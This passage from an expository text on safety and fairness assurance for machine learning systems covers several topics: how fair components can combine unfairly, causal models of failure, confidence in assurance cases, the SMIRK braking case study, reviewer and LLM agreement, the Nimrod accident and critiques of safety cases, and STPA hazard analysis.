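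Another theorem covers decisions that compete for the same person. Suppose two people are equally suited to a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A grocery company bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20%, and always wins when both companies bid. The first person then sees the job advertisement 10% of the time and the second 40%, although the employer treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, whatever rule decides the winner, some pair of fair classifiers will produce unfair results like this when they compete.

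The example for groups resembles the employer's two steps. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a positive decision. In the other group, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If people have two tries and need one success, 93.75% of the first group succeed but only 87.5% of the second. If they need two successes, 56.25% of the first group succeed and 62.5% of the second. The equal averages hid a difference in how the chances were spread within each group, just as the detector's average hid the people it never recognised.

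These theorems show that fair parts can combine unfairly but don't show that this is common, though Dwork and Ilvento cite field studies of advertising that found the effect. Some combinations are safe. If two fair colleges each admit every applicant with a probability of at least 50%, the gap between two applicants' chances of getting a place can't exceed the difference in their qualifications. In the advertising case, the website could pick one advertiser at random and run only that advertiser's classifier, though it would then show fewer advertisements. Parts that look unfair can also form a fair system if they are combined carefully. Auditing components separately is therefore not enough to establish whether the whole system is fair.

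### One aggregate score

A single score works best when every result is in the same unit and a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. The hospital that valued a found case at nine needless follow-ups could subtract 97 wrong flags from 243 and get a meaningful answer. A score also lets a team rank many candidate models quickly, using a rule it set before seeing the results.

The main weakness of a score is that it allows trades nobody would accept. A system that scores 0.95 on performance, 0.95 on explainability and 0.2 on fairness has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on all three. In the robotaxi example, a fall in total injuries hid a rise among residents beside the waiting area, and the ventilator team's spider diagram allowed the same kind of trade. A minimum for each measure would prevent the worst trades but would not have caught the detector that misses the same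 person repeatedly, because that fault lies in how the errors occur together.

### A causal model of how the system fails

A causal model can represent how errors occur together. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the engineering practice of tracing a failure back to its cause. Limits in the training data or the design leave a machine learning model with an *insufficiency*, such as unreliable recognition of wheelchair users. A *triggering condition*, such as a wheelchair user crossing at dusk, exposes the insufficiency and produces an error. The error becomes a safety failure only if later processing does not catch it and the system acts unsafely.

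Burton sorts evidence into four categories according to the part of this chain it addresses.

| Category | What the team learns | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often the system fails in representative tests | Share of pedestrians missed for too many frames |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Which errors the model makes, and under what conditions | Runs of misses, or errors after small changes to the image |
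| Operation-time measures | What share of the remaining errors the system catches in use | Comparison with another sensor |
| Design-time measures | Which changes reduce the insufficiencies | A more balanced training set |

The evidence has to show that the system meets a quantitative target, which Burton calls the acceptance criterion (AC). If λ is the share of test inputs on which the system breaks its safety requirements, the condition is 1 − λ ≥ AC. Direct measurement can seldom show this when failures are rare. Confirming a target of one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to contain each condition as often as it occurs in use. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of daytime scenes and 5% of night scenes. If 1% of the test scenes are at night, the measured failure rate is 0.15%, but if 20% of real driving is at night, the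 real rate is 1.08%. Burton accepts that nobody can fully know the real mix of conditions for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

The other categories partly compensate for this. For each class of error, the team sets one target for the model and another for the share of those errors that the operation-time measures must catch. If the evidence meets all these targets, the team infers that the system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls this inference inductive and says the aim is to choose evidence that minimizes the "leap of faith".

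Burton's paper gives no worked figures, but a simple case shows how the categories fit together. Suppose the system may fail to react to at most 0.1% of pedestrians. The model makes brief errors with 2% of them, and a filter that compares successive frames catches 99% of these, leaving 0.02%. It makes sustained errors with another 0.3%, and a second sensor catches 80% of these, leaving 0.06%. The total of 0.08% meets the target. But if the sustained errors mostly happen in heavy rain, when the second sensor catches only half of them, 0.15% remain and the total rises to 0.17%. The team therefore has to test the second sensor on the errors the model actually makes, not on randomly selected scenes.

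This is a better way to combine performance evidence than an average, because it shows which test must cover which error. It also explains why Burton thinks AUC and similar overall measures are of limited use for safety: missed pedestrians are more dangerous than false alarms and harder to catch afterwards, and sustained errors are harder to catch than scattered ones. The weakness is that engineers draw the chain largely from their own judgement, so a triggering condition they never thought of has no error class, target or test. The model also takes the safety requirements as given, so it can't help decide whether 0.1% is acceptable or for whom.

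Burton's later work focuses on the uncertainty that remains. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) trace it to the environment, imperfect observations and the technical system. They conclude that teams need qualitative arguments as well as numbers and must keep revising both after deployment. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and that of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose extensions to conventional methods that together "may go some way" to reducing those gaps. This modest claim is fitting because triggering conditions are difficult to list in advance.

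### Causal methods as a way to balance several goals

Burton's model explains failures, but a causal graph of the data, like those used to define counterfactual fairness, is intended for wider use. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* that causal methods are essential for balancing fairness, privacy, robustness, accuracy and explainability. They attribute many conflicts between these goals to models learning correlations without regard to what produced them. Their example is COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that more often classified Black defendants as high-risk. A causal model might show that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods had distorted the records, and correcting for this could make the predictions both fairer and more accurate.

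The same reasoning applies to the other goals. Adding random noise to all the data protects privacy but makes a model less accurate, often most for small groups. A causal graph could show which pathways reveal private facts, so that a team could obscure only those. Relationships that reflect real causes should also hold up better when a model moves to a new hospital and be easier to explain.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) make the argument more precise in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* by treating each goal as a requirement that a model stay stable under some change. Fairness requires stability when a person's group changes, privacy when one person's record is removed from the training data, and robustness when the setting changes. An explainable model should respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. By contrast, a model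 can improve its accuracy on past data by using any predictive correlation, stable or not. A causal graph lets a team block some pathways and keep others, instead of suppressing every correlation with an attribute such as age.

The researchers tested this on 6,000 simulated patients, with a model that predicts readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. In the simulation, age affects laboratory results, which they treat as a legitimate influence on the prediction, and insurance type, which they treat as an unfair one. Each hospital's equipment also leaves marks on its images that have no effect on readmission. The researchers compared five methods. One that penalised any difference in predictions between age groups lost accuracy, because it weakened the legitimate influence along with the unfair one. The model built from the causal graph used only laboratory results and the identity of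 the hospital, and scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, which was also trained on data from extra simulated hospitals, scored best on a hospital that none of the methods had been trained on.

The result illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence that it works. Binkyte and colleagues wrote the equations that generated the data, so the graph was correct by construction. They measured explainability as the share of variation in a model's output that came from the inputs they had approved. The causal model used only those inputs, so its perfect score was guaranteed, as they acknowledge. They measured both fairness and privacy through insurance type, so dropping that variable improved both.

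A less obvious problem with the accuracy result is that only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly, and the hospital affects readmission. Age and insurance type also affect readmission in the simulated data, so dropping them should reduce accuracy somewhat. A model with all four pieces of information should be at least as accurate as the causal one, so the simulation doesn't show that the causal approach avoids a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

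Outside a simulation, the team has to draw the causal graph itself and may get it wrong. Suppose half of a hospital's discharged patients receive home visits, and 10% of them are readmitted, compared with 20% of the others. The visits may prevent readmission, or nurses may mostly visit patients who have family support and would have done well anyway. The records fit both accounts. If the hospital extends visits to everyone, the overall readmission rate falls from 15% to 10% if the first account is right and stays at 15% if the second is. A team that wrongly drew an arrow from visits to readmission would give patients a misleading explanation, expect its model to stay reliable after the change, and perhaps approve visits as a legitimate influence on predictions. A shared causal model is attractive because it supports claims about explanation, performance and fairness together, but its main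 weakness is that one wrong arrow would undermine all three.

Trials and deliberate policy changes can test some arrows in a causal graph, but they can't settle value judgments. The simulation counts insurance type as an unfair influence. But if the hospital used the predictions to decide who gets extra nursing, ignoring insurance would cause it to miss some of the patients most likely to return. Binkyte and colleagues concede that people may object to a prediction based on a genuine cause, and that causal methods can only make such disagreements explicit. That is useful, but the affected groups would still have to resolve the disagreements through negotiation, as in the robotaxi service.

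### A structured argument

A structured argument can combine evidence that shares no common unit or causal graph. In the case for a sepsis policy, an off-policy estimate of survival and a count of sudden dose changes can support separate claims, so a good result on one can't hide a bad result on the other. The argument can also include claims that no test could settle, such as that insurance type is an unfair influence, and record the reasons for them and who agreed to them. An assurance case can therefore include the other two approaches, using a causal model to justify a step and a score as one item of evidence.

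The weakness is that people have to judge whether each step is sound, and a neat diagram can make a poor step look better than it is. The ventilator team's argument, for example, had no branch for premature extubation. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter kind of assurance case, describes existing cases as "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

Before combining two results, a team can check a few things, whatever notation it uses. The results have to come from the same version of the system, unlike the two sets of tests on different sepsis policies, and they have to apply to the same people and conditions. The way the team combines them has to match how the system works, since two screening steps combine differently when applicants must pass both and when one is enough. If the team counts the results as separate support for a claim, it needs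 a reason to think that a single mistake could not have produced both.

### How much confidence the combination deserves

Engineers have two main ways of assessing confidence in an argument. One is to write separate arguments for why the main argument can be trusted. In a method that Burton and Herd describe, the team marks each point where the safety argument assumes that a context is correct, an item of evidence is trustworthy or a step of reasoning is valid, and attaches a confidence argument there. The BIG argument also allows confidence arguments. The team gives grounds for each assumption, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are too small to matter. For the hospital's screening model, the team would use one to defend the assumption that the test patients resemble the hospital's own. This method keeps the main argument readable, but it doesn't produce an overall level of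 confidence.

The second way is to give each part a probability and calculate the probability of the top claim from them. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.993⁷ = 95.2%, and subtracting the total doubt gives 100% − 7 × 0.7% = 95.1%. If confidence in each part were 95%, the two methods would give only 70% and 65%. A full safety case has far more than seven parts, so each part would need even higher confidence to reach 95% overall.

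Multiplying the parts' probabilities assumes that the parts are independent. When every part has to be true, the product can be too low if the parts share an assumption. If seven parts each have a 5% chance of being false but can only be false together, the claim is 95% likely, not the 70% that multiplying gives. Subtracting the sum of the parts' chances of being false from 100% gives a minimum probability for the claim whether or not the parts are independent, provided that those chances are right and the parts together establish the claim.

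When several results support the same part of an argument, a team can become overconfident by treating them as independent. Suppose a team thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that a safe system passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30%. One pass raises the probability that the system is safe to 75%, and three independent passes raise it to 96%. But if all three tests use the same wrongly labelled images, so that the second and third always repeat the first result, the probability should stay at 75%. The wildfire team's training and internal test images had a similar weakness, since both were labelled using the same rules. Evidence from different kinds of methods can also share a flaw. If a hospital's records leave out patients who were too ill to be transferred there, a performance test, a fairness test and a causal estimate based on those records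 will all leave them out.

A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them, can represent such dependence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a network that connects the completeness of the data, the model's uncertainty and the adequacy of the tests to estimate confidence in a machine learning component. This improves on multiplying all the values together, but people still have to choose the links and supply the probabilities.

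Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead of the usual expert panel to estimate such probabilities, so that others can repeat the procedure. However, repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate. Models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than a single model's estimate.

Practitioners mostly avoid numerical methods for assessing confidence in assurance cases. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 relied on review by other people, and 12 had searched for defeaters. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. One objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers may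 trust it. The paper also cites Graydon and Holloway, whose attempts to reproduce published examples of these methods mostly failed or gave implausible results.

The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. One interviewee said their organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched one of these cases systematically for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case), it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed before, and about 12 were hard to fix.

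## Whether argument templates are repeatable and make systems safer

A completed argument can still be unsound, as that company's search showed. Researchers have some evidence that different teams can apply the same argument template, less on whether reviewers then reach the same judgement, and almost none on whether the resulting systems cause less harm. Each of these three questions needs separate evidence.

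### An AMLAS safety case from outside York

The wildfire safety case involved the university that developed AMLAS, so it could not show that others can use the method. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a two-year Swedish project that they believe was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone but its developers. They worked through all six stages and published the code, the data and the complete argument. AMLAS's developers gave them a workshop, so the project shows that outsiders can follow the method with some help.

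SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If the object passes both checks and meets a few simple rules, the car brakes. The system is deliberately limited to a straightforward country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

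Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one, and set numerical limits for both. They adapted most of their requirements from another group's pedestrian detection system and took the 93% accuracy target from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. They say they validated this figure in a feasibility study and in system tests, but they don't explain why 93% is safe enough for a road. If teams copy numbers from a template's examples, their safety cases will match even if nobody has justified the numbers.

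Scripts generated the images from 4,928 simulated scenes with people and 100 with simple shapes. The developers trained the detector on three human figures in casual or business clothes. Engineers from another company then tested it on about 209,000 images, in which the people were a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker.

| Requirement (within 80 m unless stated) | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
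|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% of pedestrians | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| No more than 0.1 false detections per 100 images | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in no more than 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system met every requirement, but they compared the last row with a limit of 3%, whereas their written requirement allows only 1%. The detector alone fails the written requirement on false detections, and the combination fails the one on repeated misses. The earlier example of a detector that misses the same person in successive frames shows why repeated misses matter.

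Adding the anomaly detector also affected the three figures very differently. Across all distances, it raised the number of images in which the system missed the road worker from 54 to 2,600 (3.8% of his images), but raised the number for the businesswoman only from 74 to 87. The training data contained nobody dressed like a road worker, which may be why the anomaly detector rejected him. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group, but most of the missed children were more than 80 m away, outside the range that the requirements cover. SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection could stop it from braking. It did brake in all four main system tests that featured the road worker.

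In the 25 main system tests with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one collision, the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Both tests counted as passes because the criterion was that the car started to brake. SMIRK never braked wrongly in the tests with other objects, but the objects were only spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. The team acknowledges that nothing appears in a simulated scene unless someone adds it, so these tests provide little evidence of how SMIRK would respond to the shadows, animals and signs on a real road.

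The team also reported spending a lot of time agreeing on what a false positive was, because the standard measure counts a correctly detected pedestrian as one if the box around them is too far out of place. Industrial partners were very reluctant to let their names appear anywhere that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. In a real safety case, this omission would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

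Outsiders can find the 1% discrepancy and the road worker's results because the team published so much, which is a good argument for open safety cases. These findings are also a reason not to treat a completed template as proof that its claims hold. To test repeatability directly, researchers could give several teams the same system and template, then compare the teams' hazards, requirements and conclusions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AMLAS.

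### Surveys and libraries of templates

The wider literature does not fill this gap. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 92 studies published between January 2003 and October 2023. Most of the patterns concern safety or security. The survey found only a few studies on ethics, and it calls for new patterns for fairness, bias and explainability. The University of York accounts for 65 author affiliations, about three times as many as the next institution, and research groups seldom work with one another. Such a field can produce many templates with little independent testing. The survey counts publications and citations, which don't show whether a second team could use a pattern successfully.

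Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a library of reusable templates for AI. They note that one organisation's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's. Their library sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. A claim can be that the system has a property, that it stays within a limit, or that it can or cannot do something. They then combine these elements into four patterns:

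- evaluating a system whose abilities its developers discover only after training
- arguing that a system adds no unacceptable risk compared with what it replaces, when no agreed correct answers exist
- keeping the argument current as the model changes
- deciding whether a risk falls below an acceptable threshold.

A shared vocabulary should make safety cases easier to compare. But the categories overlap by design, so two teams could classify the same claim differently and both be right. The comparative pattern also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In a similar comparison, the wildfire team allowed one state as many false alerts as an existing service gave the whole country. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. One example from the library's designers can show that it is usable, but not that other teams would use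 it consistently.

### Whether reviewers agree

Even if two teams complete a template in the same way, their reviewers may disagree about whether the argument is good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses two safety experts' ratings of objections that a language model generated to safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The experts gave each objection separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered.

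| Part of the objection | Cohen's kappa, cruise control | Cohen's kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the cruise control case, the two experts agreed on 42 of 75 objections when scoring why a flaw mattered. Because both gave most objections the top score, they would have agreed on about 43 by chance.

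This is weak agreement on an important part of the reviewer's job, though it comes from only two people. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to imitate the experts' scores, and it achieved an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and sensitivity) of 0.84. Because they trained it on objections that the experts had scored identically, it can apply the experts' shared standard more consistently but can't establish who is right when they disagree.

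Language models have disagreed with one another as well. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers. The models' average scores were all middling, but their agreement was low. *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures agreement among more than two reviewers, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The models also sometimes invented flaws. One wrongly reported that the pump's case had no evidence about delivering too little of the drug, apparently because it had confused two claims with the same label.

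These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the error rates are probably out of date. The study is also limited because one of the researchers graded all 960 reviews, and the team had no agreed list of real flaws to compare them with. Neither study had independent assessors accept or reject a whole case, which is the judgement a regulator has to make.

### Arguments that language models draft

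Automation could make templates much less work to complete. A roadmap from the US aviation regulator says AI could generate certification documents automatically. NASA safety researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote this in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* as an example of the "buzz" that led them to look for scientific support.

*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed recent trials, in cybersecurity. It uses an agent that searches a company's documents and drafts arguments that a product complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The agent drafted 70 assurance cases for a ground-based wildfire monitor, covering seven legal requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence in the drafts, 307 (86%) cited a document. The other 49 cited none,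 and could help the company find gaps in its records.

A citation gives the claimed source of the evidence, but that document may be wrong or irrelevant, and Ikhwantri and colleagues say they did not measure correctness. They also trained a checker to judge whether the text of one part of an argument supports the next. It was 88% accurate, but the test had at most 30 pairs of statements. They had an average of ten drafts for each requirement, so they could also have measured whether the agent made the same argument each time, which would have been direct evidence of repeatability.

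Machine-written cases may also differ from human ones in ways that counting citations does not detect. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives an example where a language model linked its claims in a different pattern from the human author.

Even a flawless draft from an agent might remove part of the benefit of writing an assurance case. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield, a long-standing advocate of assurance cases, considers whether people produce good cases despite the struggle or because of it. If engineers discover problems while trying to write the argument, an agent that writes it for them could leave those problems undiscovered. A company could test this by planting known faults in a design and comparing how many engineers find with and without the agent.

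### The loss of a Nimrod and the case against safety cases

Critics doubt that safety cases prevent accidents. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had done most of the work on the aircraft's safety case only a few years earlier, which was an opportunity to find design flaws that had been there for decades.

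Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the exercise had become paperwork. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. When BAE Systems presented its work to the customer, more than 40% of the hazards were still "open" and more than 30% were "unclassified".

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method makes this kind of failure more likely. Because of confirmation bias, people asked to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead. The SMIRK team may have shown this bias on a small scale when it recorded a pass against a limit three times as generous as its own requirement, though that could equally have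 been a simple mistake.

Critics also point out that little of the evidence about assurance cases is empirical. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a report for NASA, and in 2017 they organised the benefits that supporters claim into seven groups, with the evidence for and against each. According to Odu and colleagues, Graydon's review of 20 studies that proposed writing assurance arguments in formal logic found that many of them speculated about the benefits without demonstrating them.

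Defenders of safety cases can reasonably point out that Haddon-Cave concluded a careful safety case would have identified the Nimrod's fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping the method but shortening the documents and renaming them "risk cases" to focus attention on danger. But a method that works only when people apply it carefully needs some protection against careless use. The search for defeaters is one such protection, and it directly answers Leveson's objection by making someone responsible for attacking the argument. It is encouraging that the company found 25 problems this way, though this is a single anecdote about flaws in a document, not about accidents.

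Airliners became very safe mainly under prescriptive standards, so safety cases are not necessary for safety in every industry. Defenders can point out that safety cases suit new technology such as machine learning, but that doesn't show that they make systems safer.

Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether safety cases make systems safer, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 20 organisations use safety cases and 20 similar ones do not. Over ten years, the first group has five serious accidents and the second has ten. Even if safety cases made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. Industries have also tended to adopt safety cases after disasters, while changing their equipment, training and inspections. Experiments with planted faults would be more practical, but they would measure how many faults people find rather than how much harm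 safety cases prevent.

### Hazard analysis of social and ethical harms

The main alternative is to put the effort into hazard analysis. E-LENS adapted Leveson's method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which can find hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. This makes STPA suitable for social harms, which often come from how people use a model.

Amsterdam's Smart Check can illustrate the four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a needless investigation, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flagging applicants without good reason. Then they draw the *control structure*, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. For Smart Check, it would include the city council, the welfare department, the data team, the model, the employee who checks its flags, the investigators and the applicants.

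The third step is to consider how each instruction or decision in this structure could be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to take a necessary action | The employee does not cancel a wrong flag |
| An action causes a hazard | The model flags a correct application |
| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The city checks the threshold only after screening real applicants |
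| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | An investigation continues after the applicant has explained the discrepancy |

In the last step, the analysts look for causes. The model might flag too many correct applications because its training cases were unrepresentative, and the department might not notice because nobody investigates unflagged applications. The analysts therefore add a requirement that the city test the threshold on ordinary applications before the model affects anyone. An analysis like this could have exposed the threshold problem before the pilot, although causes are easier to find once the result is known.

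For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers found existing practices disjointed and inconsistent. They also asked for first reactions to STPA and to *failure mode and effects analysis*, which lists how each part or step could fail and how serious the results would be. The responses suggested that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

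In a second study that year, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues applied both methods themselves to text-to-image systems. They found functional, social and ethical hazards in how teams prepared data, how models worked together and how people used the product. Tests of the model alone could easily miss such hazards. This is fair evidence that the methods can find social harms, but neither study compared the methods with a team's usual process or measured whether fewer people were harmed.

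An assurance case is still needed alongside STPA when someone has to justify a decision to use a system. STPA identifies hazards, possible causes and requirements, but it doesn't show that the finished system meets those requirements or that the remaining risk is acceptable. For Smart Check, the threshold requirement would become a claim in the assurance case, supported by the test on ordinary applications. STPA also couldn't establish whether profiling every applicant was proportionate, and the analysts would consider that objection only if they counted unjustified profiling as a loss.

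An assurance case can't replace hazard analysis either. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's warning that a general search for defeaters may be no substitute for safety analysis, because a flaw in an argument is different from a way the system can fail. If the Nimrod's analysts had not recognised that fuel could reach the hot pipe, a reviewer could have checked every step of their argument without finding the fire risk.
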